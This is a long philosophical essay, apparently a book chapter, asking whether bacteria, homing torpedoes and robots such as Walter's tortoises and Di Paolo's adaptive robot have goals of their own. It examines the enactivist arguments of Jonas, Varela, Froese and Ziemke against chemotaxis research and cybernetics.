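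Later work on the mechanism explains why. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant, and this reduces the amount of a signaling protein that makes the motors turn clockwise. Enzymes then reset the receptors, but more slowly. The delay of about four seconds serves as a short memory, which lets the cell compare the present concentration with that of a moment ago. The signal never depends on what happens to the galactose afterwards. Thompson writes that sucrose's status as a nutrient is not simply a matter of how it bonds to other molecules in the membrane. That is true, but the attraction that Adler studied does depend on the bonding.

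Natural selection is the usual explanation for the match between what attracts bacteria and what feeds them. Cells whose receptors happened to bind useful chemicals found more food and left more descendants. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* (2017) describes a receptor in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* that binds several compounds related to benzoate. The bacterium can grow on only one of 15 close variants, and the receptor binds that one far more tightly. That compound occupies half the receptors at a concentration of about 7 micromolar, compared with an average of 63 micromolar for the others. But the signal does not depend on uptake or metabolism, and the cell is also attracted to compounds it cannot grow on. A biologist would expect a receptor to have these properties if selection had shaped it to detect food.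 Teleonomy, purely "as-if" talk of purpose, was intended for this kind of case.

### Can the bacterium eat sucrose?

Varela's choice of sugar causes a further problem, because many laboratory strains of *E. coli* cannot live on sucrose. Stephens, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Scr and Csc pathways for sucrose utilization co-exist in E. coli*, report that strains derived from MG1655, a standard laboratory strain, lack both known sets of genes for using it. *E. coli* W is the best-known exception, according to *Generation of an E. coli platform strain for improved sucrose utilization* (2019). Stephens and colleagues also tested 32 intestinal strains from different lineages, all from healthy students, with sucrose as the only source of carbon and energy. Six grew about as fast as bacteria normally do on glucose, nine grew more slowly, and 17 did not grow significantly.

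Hazelbauer's summary of what the main receptors of *E. coli* detect also omits sucrose. The sugars it includes are maltose, galactose and ribose. So *E. coli*, the bacterium biologists have studied most closely, is a poor example of swimming toward sucrose as food.

This error is easy to correct. Thompson also mentions aspartate, an amino acid that *E. coli* both eats and has a receptor for. Hazelbauer describes how cells growing on a soft gel eat the serine around them first and then the aspartate. This creates gradients, which the cells follow outward in expanding rings. Metabolism does affect where these cells swim, but by changing their surroundings.

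The facts about sucrose also support Varela's claim about nutrition better than his own example does. Stephens and colleagues took a strain with neither set of genes and gave it a small ring of DNA carrying one set, which allowed it to grow on sucrose. The sugar had not changed, and the strain had no history of living on it, but sucrose was now food for the cell because the cell's chemistry could use it. The researchers measured growth and fermentation, not swimming, and there is no reason to suppose that the new genes also made sucrose attractive.

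### When the cell gets it wrong

Enactivists can use Adler's result to support their view. If a bacterium swims toward a useless chemical relative of galactose, it seems natural to call this a mistake. A mistake requires a standard other than the cell's actual behavior, since otherwise whatever attracted the cell would count as good for it. Metabolism supplies such a standard, and the behavior fails to meet it because the chemical does nothing to keep the cell within its viability set.

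This is a good reply, but it separates what is good for the cell, which depends on its metabolism, from what the cell treats as good, which in Adler's experiments depends on its receptors. Varela's example had joined the two. Sense-making was supposed to be the organism's own evaluation of what it meets. If receptors shaped by natural selection do the evaluating, and metabolism only determines afterwards whether the result was useful, then the cell's present struggle to keep itself going does not explain why galactose attracts it.

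Philosophers who explain biological functions by natural selection can also account for the mistake, without giving the individual cell a purpose of its own. They can say that the receptor is *for* finding galactose because that is what it did for the cell's ancestors, and that it misfires when it binds something else. This account differs from the enactivist one when a cell's metabolism has recently changed, for example when it has become able to live on sucrose. Enactivists can say directly that sucrose is good for this cell, whereas an account based on past selection needs some other notion of benefit. That favors the enactivists on what is good for the cell, but it does not show that the cell is guided by what is good for it.

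### Bacteria that respond to their own metabolism

Adler's conclusion does not hold for all bacteria. Egbert and colleagues review research on *Azospirillum brasilense*, in which nearly all of his findings are reversed. Chemicals related to an attractant do not attract this bacterium if it cannot metabolize them. If researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops being attracted to that chemical but is still attracted to the others. If another usable food is present, none of the attractants tested has any effect.

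Adler reported that *E. coli* metabolizes glycerol without being attracted to it, but Igor Zhulin and his collaborators later saw it swim toward glycerol at similar concentrations. Its attraction to oxygen also depends on its using the oxygen. *E. coli* can still gather near some chemicals after researchers have removed most of the usual signaling pathway. One possible reason is that fumarate, an ordinary product of metabolism, acts directly on the motor and makes tumbling more likely. *Bacterial Chemotaxis: Introverted or Extroverted?* (2013), which compares receptor-based and metabolism-based mechanisms in a computer model, notes evidence that *E. coli* may use both. Using both would make sense because a receptor can respond to food before the cell has eaten any, while metabolism can register the effect of a chemical for which the cell has no receptor.

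Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how much a cell could do with metabolism alone. Their simulated cells have no receptors. Each contains a catalyst that uses material and energy from the surroundings to make more of itself, producing some waste. The catalyst steadily decays, so it disappears if supplies fail for long enough. This chemistry affects movement only through the chance of tumbling, which is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A cell with little catalyst therefore moves mostly in straight runs, while one with plenty tumbles so often that it hardly goes anywhere.

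The researchers spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square and varied what was in it:

- When they put a supply of material and energy in one place, the cells collected around it.
- When they also spread a second, equally usable supply over the whole square, the cells no longer collected at the first. They were already making enough catalyst to stay where they were.
- When they put different supplies in two corners, the cells collected at both. The researchers then added a chemical that made one supply unusable, and the cells left that corner but not the other.
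- When they added a substance that interfered with metabolism, the cells moved away from it.
- When the cells needed an ingredient from the left side of the square before they could use the supply on the right, only those that had picked it up collected on the right.
- When two supplies increased in different directions and there was a patch of poison as well, the cells collected where the combination let their metabolism run well, which was not where either supply was richest.

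The first four results match observations of real bacteria. They also support the enactivist claim in a way that *E. coli* swimming toward galactose does not, because what attracts or repels these cells depends on what a chemical does to their metabolism. A cell can therefore avoid a poison that neither it nor its ancestors ever met. Egbert and colleagues imagine two substances that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A cell guided by its metabolism would respond correctly to either substance alone and to both together, whereas one guided by receptors would have to evolve special machinery to do so.

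The model shows that metabolism can guide a cell in this way, but it is weaker evidence that *self-production* does the guiding. Egbert and colleagues point out that the cells do not strictly need a catalyst that makes more of itself, since a simpler reaction would produce much of the same behavior. The researchers also took the membrane as given and chose the rule that connects the catalyst to tumbling. If they had reversed that rule, so that cells tumbled when they had little catalyst and ran when they had plenty, the same metabolism would have kept the cells where they were starving and driven them away from food. Metabolism determines which rule is good for the cell, but not which rule the cell has, which in a real bacterium is presumably the work of natural selection. The cells also use no energy to swim, their food never runs out, and the researchers had not yet tested how far the results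 depend on the particular numbers they chose.

The simulated cells are not clearly adaptive by Di Paolo's definition either, although he is one of the model's three authors. A cell's chance of tumbling depends on how much catalyst it has, not on whether the amount is rising or falling, so a recovering cell and a dying cell with the same amount are equally likely to tumble. *E. coli* has the opposite shortcoming, because its receptors let it respond to a trend in the water but not to one in its own condition. Egbert and colleagues report that in a further version of the model, one extra chemical was enough to make the simulated cells climb gradients instead of merely stopping where conditions are good.

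### Is more sugar better than enough?

In the second of these experiments, the cells ignore a rich supply of food because they already have enough. This makes sense if a cell's only concern is to stay alive, but it does not fit Thompson's remark that more sucrose is better than less. Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that enactivists have never settled whether they mean that staying alive is all that matters to a cell or that more food is better.

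Barrett argues that when enactivists define value precisely, they define it as a prohibition. States that threaten the system's existence are bad, and all other states are equally acceptable. Yet they also want value to mean more than this. Weber and Varela described self-maintenance as self-affirmation, which sounds like a positive good, and later enactivists describe organisms as enriching their identities, not just maintaining them. Barrett finds that Di Paolo's revision clarifies the link between self-maintenance and sense-making but leaves this ambiguity unresolved. Strictly speaking, an adaptive system aims only to return to safety, and any change for the better is luck.

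He adds that Di Paolo defines behavior as regulation, and regulation as a response to the approach of the boundary. It seems to follow that nothing an organism does when it is out of danger counts as behavior. A hungry *E. coli* swimming toward aspartate would then be behaving, while a well-fed one making the same movements would be undergoing an event, like a cell carried by a current, and hardly anyone would want to distinguish them that way.

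The best reply is that no state of a precarious system is really safe, because even a cell far from the boundary would reach it if it did nothing. Di Paolo could therefore drop the requirement that the organism be close to the boundary and rank all viable states by how long the cell could last in them, or how much disturbance it could survive. In the invented example, a cell losing 2 units a minute would reach the boundary in 20 minutes if its reserve is 60, and in 30 minutes if its reserve is 80. More sugar is then better even for a cell that already has enough, so a well-fed bacterium that swims toward food is behaving after all.

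This answers the technical point and supports Thompson's "better than less". But the ranking still depends only on how long the cell will last. Some bacteria can turn into spores, which are almost inactive and can survive for years without food. The ranking would put a spore above a growing cell. Jonas's remark about the rock also counts against it. Growth is another problem, because a bacterium with plenty of sugar grows and divides in two rather than just building up a larger reserve, and it is hard to say whether the original cell still exists after it divides.

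Barrett's main doubt is whether a value of this kind could ever account for what people value, such as creativity and enjoyment. Di Paolo and others have suggested that one organism can contain several self-maintaining patterns, each with its own norms, so not every value has to come from metabolism. Barrett agrees that this makes the theory considerably richer but points out that each pattern would still value only its own persistence.

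## The torpedo and the robot with a hunger signal

An *E. coli* cell swimming toward aspartate and a torpedo homing in on the noise of a ship's propellers both steer by what they sense. If anything, the torpedo steers better, because a bacterium that is off course can only tumble into a random new direction. Enactivists still hold that the bacterium has a goal of its own and the torpedo does not, so the difference must lie in something other than steering.

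The founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw no such difference. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as the narrowing of a gap between the present state and an intended one.

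### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and his colleagues looked only at an object's inputs and outputs, and ignored how it works inside. They called behavior purposeful if one can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. For the torpedo, that condition is contact with the ship.

They did not think every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is built for randomness. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final position. A gun can be used to hit a target, but it can also be fired at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works.

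The torpedo differs from the gun because it uses negative feedback. Let *e* be the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship. A simple mechanism turns the torpedo at a rate of −*ke*, where *k* is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. If the ship is 10 degrees to one side, the torpedo turns toward it, more and more slowly as *e* approaches zero. The present error moves the rudder, so the process needs no cause from the future. Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought that scientists had discredited teleology because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. They proposed to keep the word "teleology" for behavior that negative feedback controls.

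Their best evidence that animals and machines share this mechanism came from the ways it fails. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects the other way, overshoots by more, and finally misses its target. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, make similar errors. When they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The three men suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

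This makes it plausible that feedback is part of how people carry out their purposes. But a study of inputs and outputs cannot settle whose purpose the torpedo carries out. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a later example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which a car follows a man down a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior if a mechanism were steering instead of a human being. If the car takes the same path either way, it makes none. But a human driver would want the man dead, whereas if a mechanism is steering, the only person who wants that may be an engineer miles away.

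### Running or at rest

Jonas, whose account of metabolism Weber and Varela later adopted, replied to the cyberneticists in the 1950s. He argued that sensing and moving are not enough for an animal's motivated behavior. Between them there must be a center of concern, something for which the outcome matters. He attributed one to the animal but not to the torpedo because a feedback mechanism may be running or at rest, and "in either state the machine exists", whereas an organism must stay active to exist.

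A torpedo can lie in a warehouse for a year and still be the same torpedo. Running wears it out, whereas a cell's activity replaces the molecules that the cell keeps losing. The torpedo is a particularly clear case because it blows up when it succeeds, so its goal could hardly be good for it.

That last point should not count for much, because some animals also die in reaching their goals. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. Jonas can correctly say that the salmon had to keep itself alive all the way up the river, but this does not explain why spawning is its goal. His argument at most identifies the kind of thing that can have goals.

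Organisms that can suspend and restart their metabolism are a more direct difficulty. A frozen embryo has practically no metabolism, yet it can remain in a tank for years and later develop normally. Like the torpedo, it exists at rest. Jonas could answer that the embryo lasts only because the cold has also stopped its decay, and that at temperatures where it can live, it must keep metabolizing or fall apart. This is a reasonable amendment, but it changes the contrast from one between two kinds of existence to one between how things behave under particular conditions.

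### A robot with an input called hunger

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, used Jonas's argument to criticize embodied AI, a movement that had turned from programs manipulating symbols to robots that act in the physical world. Some of its leading researchers thought this had solved the problem of meaning. They argued that a robot finding its way by bumping into real walls does not need a programmer to connect its symbols with the world.

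Froese and Ziemke agreed that purposeful behavior requires a loop between sensing and moving, but denied that such a loop is enough. The computer scientist Stan Franklin had written that the single overriding concern of any autonomous agent, human or thermostat, is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke thought a thermostat could have a concern only in a metaphorical sense.

One proposed remedy is to give the robot needs. The psychologist Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, for hunger and thirst. Other researchers added a "value system", a component whose signal strengthens or weakens the robot's behavior depending on how things are going. Froese and Ziemke object that such additions only complicate the path from sensor to motor.

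A simple robot's behavior is a function *m* = *f*(*s*), where *s* is what its sensors register and *m* is what its motors do. Adding a hunger signal *h* makes this *m* = *f*(*s*, *h*). The robot is now more flexible, because it passes by food when *h* is low and approaches it when *h* is high. But if the engineer relabels the hunger input "boredom", or just "input 7", the robot behaves exactly as before. The label "hunger" helps the engineer think about the number, but it doesn't make the robot need food.

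Relabeling cannot be the whole argument, though, because it applies equally to people. The stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which acts on the brain to increase appetite, and renaming it would not change how anyone eats. The difference between ghrelin and *h* must therefore lie in the system around the signal. A person who never responds to hunger dies, whereas a robot that never responds to *h* only fails to do what its designer intended. The objection to the hunger input thus depends on Jonas's point about existence and adds no separate reason for denying goals to robots.

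### The edge of the table

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed in 2004 that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger its actions in a way that satisfies a "viability constraint", a limit it has to stay within. They deliberately left the term vague so that it could apply to nonliving things. Their example is a robot that moves around on a table and has to avoid both standing still and falling off the edge. It counts as cognitive although it does not produce itself, so they concluded that cognition does not require autopoiesis.

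Froese and Ziemke answer by adding another rule, that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would then be cognitive only while it was on the left. But crossing the middle changes nothing for the robot, since the line matters only to the experimenter.

The edge of the table is harder to dismiss than the line down the middle, because a fall could smash the robot. Bourgine and Stewart might therefore say that the edge is a limit of the robot's own. But the robot would be safest switched off, since it would then never fall, although it would break the rule against standing still. The robot's activity exposes it to the danger and then, if all goes well, steers it away, whereas a cell that did nothing would be in danger anywhere.

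Froese and Ziemke also find Bourgine and Stewart's definition of an action too loose. It counts any interaction that changes the system's relation to its environment as an action, which would include being blown across the table by a fan. To separate what a system does from what happens to it, Froese and Ziemke use Di Paolo's idea that behavior is the regulation of an exchange. Regulation requires a regulator, and in their view only a system that sets itself apart from its surroundings can be a regulator.

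### What a machine would need

From these cases Froese and Ziemke derive two requirements:

1. Constitutive autonomy, in which a system's processes sustain one another and make up a distinct unit under precarious conditions, is necessary for intrinsic purpose.
2. Adaptivity, the capacity to detect and reverse a drift toward the limits of survival, is necessary for sense-making.

Froese and Ziemke take adaptivity from Di Paolo, who added it to explain how a system can do better or worse while it survives. The robot on the table shows why adaptivity without constitutive autonomy is not enough for sense-making, because a robot can skillfully regulate itself around a limit that means nothing to it. Froese and Ziemke call both properties necessary and expect to add others. They do not claim that the two are sufficient, so a machine with both might still lack purposes.

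They turn the requirements into two principles for engineers. A system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description" and to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint. Engineers can study regulation separately by imposing the constraint themselves, and several had done so by 2009. But for sense-making, the constraint has to come from the identity the system generates.

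Froese and Ziemke call the task of meeting the principle about identity the hard problem of enactive AI. The name recalls the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why there is any experience at all, which they do not claim to solve. An engineer normally decides what the parts of a robot are and puts them together, so the robot's identity comes from outside. Artificial evolution, in which a program generates many robot controllers and keeps the best, does not avoid this, because somebody must first specify the individuals that compete. Froese and Ziemke conclude that engineers should design an environment in which an agent forms itself and then behaves as the engineers want. They call this approach engineering "second-order emergence".

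Solving the problem could make machines more robust. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady but doesn't maintain its own sensor, so it can't control the temperature if the sensor fails. An autopoietic system maintains its own organization, including the mechanisms that do the maintaining, so every part of it could be robust.

But Froese and Ziemke seem to go too far when they demand that the designer have no direct influence on the agent. They say themselves that whether something is autopoietic depends on what kind of system it is, not on where it came from. Rosenblueth and his colleagues remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether it is born of a cat or synthesized in a laboratory. A synthetic cat would digest its food and heal its wounds like any other. If self-production is what matters, it would have purposes too, even if chemists had put every molecule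 in place. A self-producing machine may be very hard to assemble directly, but that engineering problem does not show that a directly assembled machine would lack goals.

### The argument in steps

The case that Jonas began and Froese and Ziemke extended comes to this:

1. A goal is a system's own only if it matters to the system whether it reaches the goal. (Conceptual.)
2. Nothing matters to a system unless the system has to produce and sustain itself by its own activity, and can fail. (Conceptual.)
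3. Present machines do not produce and sustain themselves. They remain the same machines when they are switched off. (A fact about machines, as of 2009.)
4. Feedback, hunger inputs and value systems change what a machine does but do not make it produce itself. (A fact about these designs.)
5. So no present machine has a goal of its own. (From 1 to 4.)
6. A goal that is not a system's own comes from a designer, user or observer. (Conceptual.)
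7. So the goals of present machines are assigned ones. (From 5 and 6.)

The list omits adaptivity because a machine that does not produce itself is already excluded, however well it regulates its behavior.

The argument is valid, and premises 3 and 4 were hard to dispute for the robots of 2009. Engineers could make premise 3 false by building a different kind of machine, so the conclusion applies only to present machines. Froese and Ziemke thought it "rather impractical – if not impossible" to design a robot with a complete metabolism, but they left open whether metabolism is the only way to meet the requirement and urged researchers to look for constitutive autonomy outside chemistry. They also noted that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing.

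No new machine could refute the conceptual premises, and the argument depends most on premise 2. Weber and Varela had argued that whatever produces itself has purposes. Premise 2 is the converse, that only what produces itself has purposes, so it needs a separate defense. Froese and Ziemke defend it mainly by elimination. They argue that feedback, value signals and limits imposed by somebody do not make a goal the system's own, whereas organisms, which we already believe to have goals, produce themselves. This defense depends on the reasons for rejecting each candidate. In an appendix, Froese and Ziemke reject natural selection because they think evolutionary history cannot explain what makes an agent's goals its own. But some philosophers regard selection and training as sources of purpose that depend neither on self-production nor on anyone's intentions. If they are right, premises 2 and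 6 are both in doubt.

### The tortoise and its hutch

The machines that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built in Bristol in the late 1940s are a harder test than the torpedo. He called them tortoises because each had a shell over its three wheels. A tortoise had a photocell, a switch that closed when the shell hit something, and a circuit with two vacuum tubes. It approached moderate light and turned away from bright light. When its battery ran low, the circuit became less sensitive, so that a bright lamp inside a hutch no longer repelled it. The tortoise then drove into the hutch, where contacts connected it to a charger. Once the battery was full, the lamp repelled it again and it drove out.

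Rosenblueth and his colleagues could readily call the tortoise's behavior purposeful. The tortoise also avoids part of the objection to Parisi's robot, because nobody has labeled one of its inputs "hunger". The battery that drives its wheels also changes its response to light, much as the amount of catalyst in Egbert and colleagues' simulated cells directly changes how often they tumble. Running out of power has a real consequence too, since the tortoise can then no longer move.

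Froese and Ziemke mention the tortoises only briefly, as early examples of machines that interact with their surroundings but do not exist precariously. Their point about a robot that recharges itself at a wall socket also applies to the tortoises. When the robot's battery is flat, it simply stops until somebody recharges it. If a tortoise ran out of power before reaching its hutch, Walter could revive it by carrying it to the charger the next morning or a year later, but feeding cannot revive an animal that has starved to death.

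This suggests that the important difference is whether failure is final. If Walter had added a device that burned out the whole circuit when the battery went flat, the tortoise would have to keep returning to its hutch to recharge or be destroyed. Few people would say that the device had given it a goal of its own. Froese and Ziemke can agree, because the tortoise still makes none of its parts and only protects them from destruction. But then the possibility of perishing cannot be what makes the charger matter to the tortoise, and enactivists have to explain why making its own parts would give a system a goal when protecting them does not. They can say that a self-producing system has its needs because of what it is, whereas Walter could remove the device and leave the tortoise otherwise unchanged. That distinguishes the two cases by where the need comes from, although Jonas had promised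 a distinction based on what is at stake.

The system in question could also be the tortoise's activity rather than the tortoise itself. The tortoise's roaming and recharging depend on each other, and if either fails, the cycle ends. Froese and Ziemke consider a similar cycle in a robot powered by microbes, and suggest that the cycle might be autonomous even though the robot is not. If so, the cycle of activity in Walter's tortoise might have met their first requirement, even though the machine did not. They admit that nobody knew how to identify an autonomous system in so abstract a domain. Until somebody does, premise 3 is secure for machines as physical objects but less so for the patterns of activity that machines take part in.

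### Is the line drawn by definition?

A critic might say that the dispute is only about how to define "purpose". The torpedo has a purpose under the definition given by Rosenblueth and his colleagues, but not under Jonas's. Froese and Ziemke even describe a class of systems that exist without precariousness, and remark that "by definition" no member of it meets their first principle.

The remark is harmless, because which machines belong in the class is still a factual question. Part of the older dispute is also factual. Rosenblueth and his colleagues wrote that no qualitative difference unique to organisms or to machines had appeared "so far". They acknowledged deep structural differences, but the ones they listed concern materials and engineering. For example, organisms consist largely of proteins and machines of metal, and an eye has millions of receptors working at once, while a television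 of their day scanned an image point by point. They did not mention that organisms make their own parts, so Jonas had found a difference of the kind they said was missing.

The objection is stronger against the step from that difference to the ownership of goals. Froese and Ziemke accept that the step does not follow logically, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is. That is a fair standard, but a coherent theory can still conflict with clear cases. If nothing could kill a woman, and she no longer needed to eat, breathe or repair herself, she would lose only her reasons for eating and for fleeing predators. She could still want to finish her novel and see her daughter happy. Premise 2 implies that neither goal would be her own, because her existence would no longer depend on anything she did.

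Enactivists could reply that we cannot really conceive of such a person, or that she acquired her concerns when she was mortal. A more promising reply is that something other than her metabolism is still precarious, such as her habits, friendships or identity as a writer, which would fade if she did not keep them up. Barandiaran's extension of autonomy to habits suggests a reply of this kind. This reply preserves premise 2 by allowing something besides a living body to be at stake, which also makes it easier for a machine to qualify.

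### Does a purpose do anything?

In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) raise a problem that affects organisms as much as machines. They still accept that things have meaning for living beings because those beings exist precariously, and they doubt that deep neural networks or newer robots have changed the situation for machines. But they argue that if physics fully determines what a living thing does, meaning has no role. A bacterium's chemistry would move it toward aspartate whether or not aspartate meant anything to it. A complete account of the bacterium could then leave out its purposes, just as a complete account of the torpedo could.

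Froese and Ziemke had made a related argument against biologists who treat all purpose as "as-if" talk. Following Jonas, they argued that such biologists must take the same view of their own reasons, and then have no genuine reason to believe their theory. This doesn't follow, because the same events in a brain may be both a chain of causes and sound reasoning. But enactivists who want to use the argument against others must show that purposes make a difference in their own theory.

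Froese and Taguchi answer that physics does not fully determine what happens at the scale of living things, which allows meaning to have an effect. In an endnote to *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, they call this a small conceptual step for scientists used to unpredictable phenomena, but acknowledge that it has profound implications for our understanding of reality.

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, develop the answer further. They begin with a test called the Participation Criterion, which requires that measurement could in principle distinguish behavior directed at an end from behavior that is not, and that physiology cannot already explain the difference. In an example they take from another philosopher, Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, and also because a complex process in his brain sets off the climbing. If the brain process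 is sufficient, his wanting seems to contribute nothing. They add that identifying his wanting with some pattern in the process comes close to eliminating it, because the pattern would then be what causes the climbing.

Irruption theory assumes that an agent's motivations make a difference to its body, that nobody can measure how they do so, and that the state of the body does not completely determine what the agent does. Together, these assumptions imply that motivation should show up in measurements only as unpredictability. Froese and colleagues call these unexplained disturbances irruptions, and propose to look for them as temporary increases in the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of brain or body activity. The organism amplifies tiny disturbances into large ones, and its organization then turns them into suitable behavior. Sid's wish to climb would briefly make his brain activity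 harder to predict, and his habits, his muscles and the slope of the hill would turn the disturbance into climbing.

Froese and colleagues describe their proposals for measuring irruptions as speculative. The theory also has a central difficulty, which is that a disturbance that is only noise does not make Sid more likely to go up the hill than down. His wish explains why something unpredictable happened, but the theory relies on the organization of his body and surroundings to explain why he did the right thing and climbed. That organization is the kind of physical factor that was supposed to make his wanting superfluous.

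Quantum physics is of limited help because, even on interpretations that leave individual events undetermined, it still fixes their probabilities. It is hard to see what purposes add unless they change those probabilities, as an increase in fluctuations would seem to require. But if they do, the enactivist theory predicts a departure from known physics inside living bodies, and nobody has observed one. An increase in entropy during effort would not be enough to show such a departure, because ordinary physiological causes can also make brain activity more variable.

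Enactivists have a less drastic option, which is to reject the demand that a purpose have effects beyond those of its physical basis. The atoms of a key do all the pushing, but the key's shape still explains why the lock opens, since a key of a different shape would not have worked. Similarly, a cell's need for sugar could consist in the way its processes depend on one another, and could explain what the cell does without any gap in the physics. Froese and colleagues would object that this describes the cell's organization but leaves out its purpose. Enactivists would still face the problem they had in 2002, of showing that this organization amounts to a purpose. They also could not deny that the torpedo has a goal on the ground that physics fully explains its path.

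## The robot whose eyes were swapped

If someone swapped the left and right sensors of a homing torpedo, its steering rule would turn it away from the target ship until the ship was behind it. Nothing in the torpedo can change this rule.

Di Paolo's 2000 conference paper, *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, describes a simulated robot that can recover from the same treatment. He took the idea from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who built a machine called the homeostat in the late 1940s. It had four connected electrical units, each with a swinging needle. When a needle swung too far, a switch kept changing its unit's settings until the needle stayed near the middle. When Ashby reversed a connection, the machine searched for settings that worked with the new wiring. He thought animals learn in a similar way. When something essential,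 such as body temperature, leaves its safe range, the animal tries different behavior until the temperature returns to that range.

### How the robot recovers

Di Paolo's robot has two light sensors, one on each side, and two motors, with a small network of simulated neurons between them. Each neuron has an upper and a lower bound for its activity. As long as the activity stays between the bounds, the neuron's connections keep their strengths. If it goes out of bounds, the connections start to change.

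Di Paolo left the details of the network to artificial evolution, which favored robots that could approach one light after another over a long period while keeping their neurons within bounds. The robots evolved with their sensors in the normal positions.

When Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, the robots could no longer approach lights. In most cases, the swap also drove neurons out of bounds, so the connections began to change. The robots failed for long periods before they approached lights again. They also eventually adapted when he drastically changed how strongly the sensors or motors responded, which suggests that evolution had not simply given them a special remedy for swapped sensors.

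The robot recovers because evolution had favored robots whose neurons were stable while they approached lights. When such a robot keeps missing the light, its neurons tend to become unstable. Its connections then change until the neurons are stable again, and an arrangement that makes them stable is likely to take the robot to the light.

A stable robot is likely to be finding lights, but a robot could also become stable while driving in circles in the dark, and its connections would then stop changing. Similarly, the robots whose neurons stayed within bounds after the swap had lost the light, but nothing in them detected the failure. The robot responds to the state of its neurons, which is normally a good guide to whether it is finding lights, much as the receptors of *E. coli* are normally a good guide to food.

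A demanding test would compare Di Paolo's robot with robots whose connections change constantly, regardless of neural activity. Some of those might also stumble on a working arrangement, but nothing would make them keep it. Di Paolo's robot can stop searching because its connections change only when neural activity goes out of bounds. He called his results preliminary and acknowledged that they left several questions unanswered.

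In a later model, Iizuka and Di Paolo gave a robot two such ranges of stability and used evolution to link each range to a different light-seeking behavior. They wanted to explain how an agent can have a preference that is not stored anywhere inside it. When the robot's neurons are in the first range, it tends to go to one kind of light, and going there helps keep them in that range. The robot may therefore stick with one light for a long time and later switch to the other. Its preference consists in this mutual support between its behavior and the state of its network.

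Engineers can want this kind of flexibility without caring whether a robot has purposes. *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots* (Baldini, 2026) argues that robots remain largely confined to factories and other controlled places because they cannot deal with the unexpected. It investigates how they could change their own behavior while operating. A delivery robot that learns to walk with a damaged leg is more useful than one that falls over, even if the delivery matters only to the customer.

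### What the robot does not have

Di Paolo discussed his robot in "Organismically-inspired robotics" (2003), where he argued that a loop between sensing and moving is not enough to give a robot a concern of its own. Froese and Ziemke later argued the same. His robot was a step toward having such a concern, because it changes its behavior when an internal condition fails and stops changing when the condition holds again. It does not need a component that represents the goal of reaching the light.

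He did not claim that the robot had a purpose of its own. He had chosen the bounds, and the only thing that happens to a neuron outside them is that its connections change. The robot and its neurons would still exist if every neuron stayed out of bounds forever, so the bounds, unlike the boundary of a viability set, are not limits on the robot's existence.

The link between stability and light also comes from outside the robot. Di Paolo could have rewarded robots for being stable while they fled from lights. Swapping their sensors would then have sent them toward lights, and recovery would have meant fleeing again. Nothing about the robot itself makes approaching lights better or worse than fleeing them. The robot illustrates how a norm could guide a system's behavior, but the norm is the experimenter's.

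One way to give a robot norms of its own would be to build it a metabolism, but that was far beyond what engineers could do. Di Paolo suggested that they could instead give robots the means to acquire a way of life, by which he meant giving them habits.

### Standards that do not come from metabolism

A habit, in this sense, is a pattern of behavior that helps to preserve the conditions for its own repetition. Practicing the violin every evening keeps the fingers supple and the pieces fresh in memory, which makes it easier to practice the next evening. After a year without playing, the fingers are stiff, the pieces are forgotten, and the habit may be gone. The habit therefore needs its own activity to persist. This is close to the enactivist definition of precariousness, except that it applies to a pattern of activity instead of a body.

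In "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005), Di Paolo used experiments with distorting goggles to argue that such patterns have norms of their own. *Visual adaptation* describes an early experiment from the 1890s, in which George Stratton spent eight days wearing goggles that turned his view by 180 degrees. At first everything looked upside down, and he found it easier to use his hands without looking. The page also cites several studies showing that adapting to distorted vision depends on being active.

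The Austrian psychologist Ivo Kohler later had people wear goggles for weeks, including some that swapped left and right. The wearers gradually learned to get around. One came to see cars driving on the correct side of the road while the writing on their license plates still looked mirror-reversed. Walking in traffic and reading seem to have recovered separately, as they would if each were a habit. A single correction to the visual image should have changed the cars and the plates together.

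The case interested Di Paolo because nobody's survival was at stake. A person wearing the goggles can sit in a chair while someone brings meals, and their metabolism goes on as before. Yet something is plainly going wrong when their hand misses the cup. Di Paolo argues that the goggles threaten an established way of seeing and moving, and that the wearer adapts to restore it. On this view, missing the cup is a failure by the standard of reaching, whether or not the wearer is thirsty.

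The adaptation has simpler explanations. The wearer wants the cup, an ordinary human desire that doesn't depend on any theory of habits. Natural selection may also have given us brains that correct our aim, because ancestors with poor aim were more likely to die. So the goggles show that people adapt when their lives are not in danger, but not that the standard comes from the habit.

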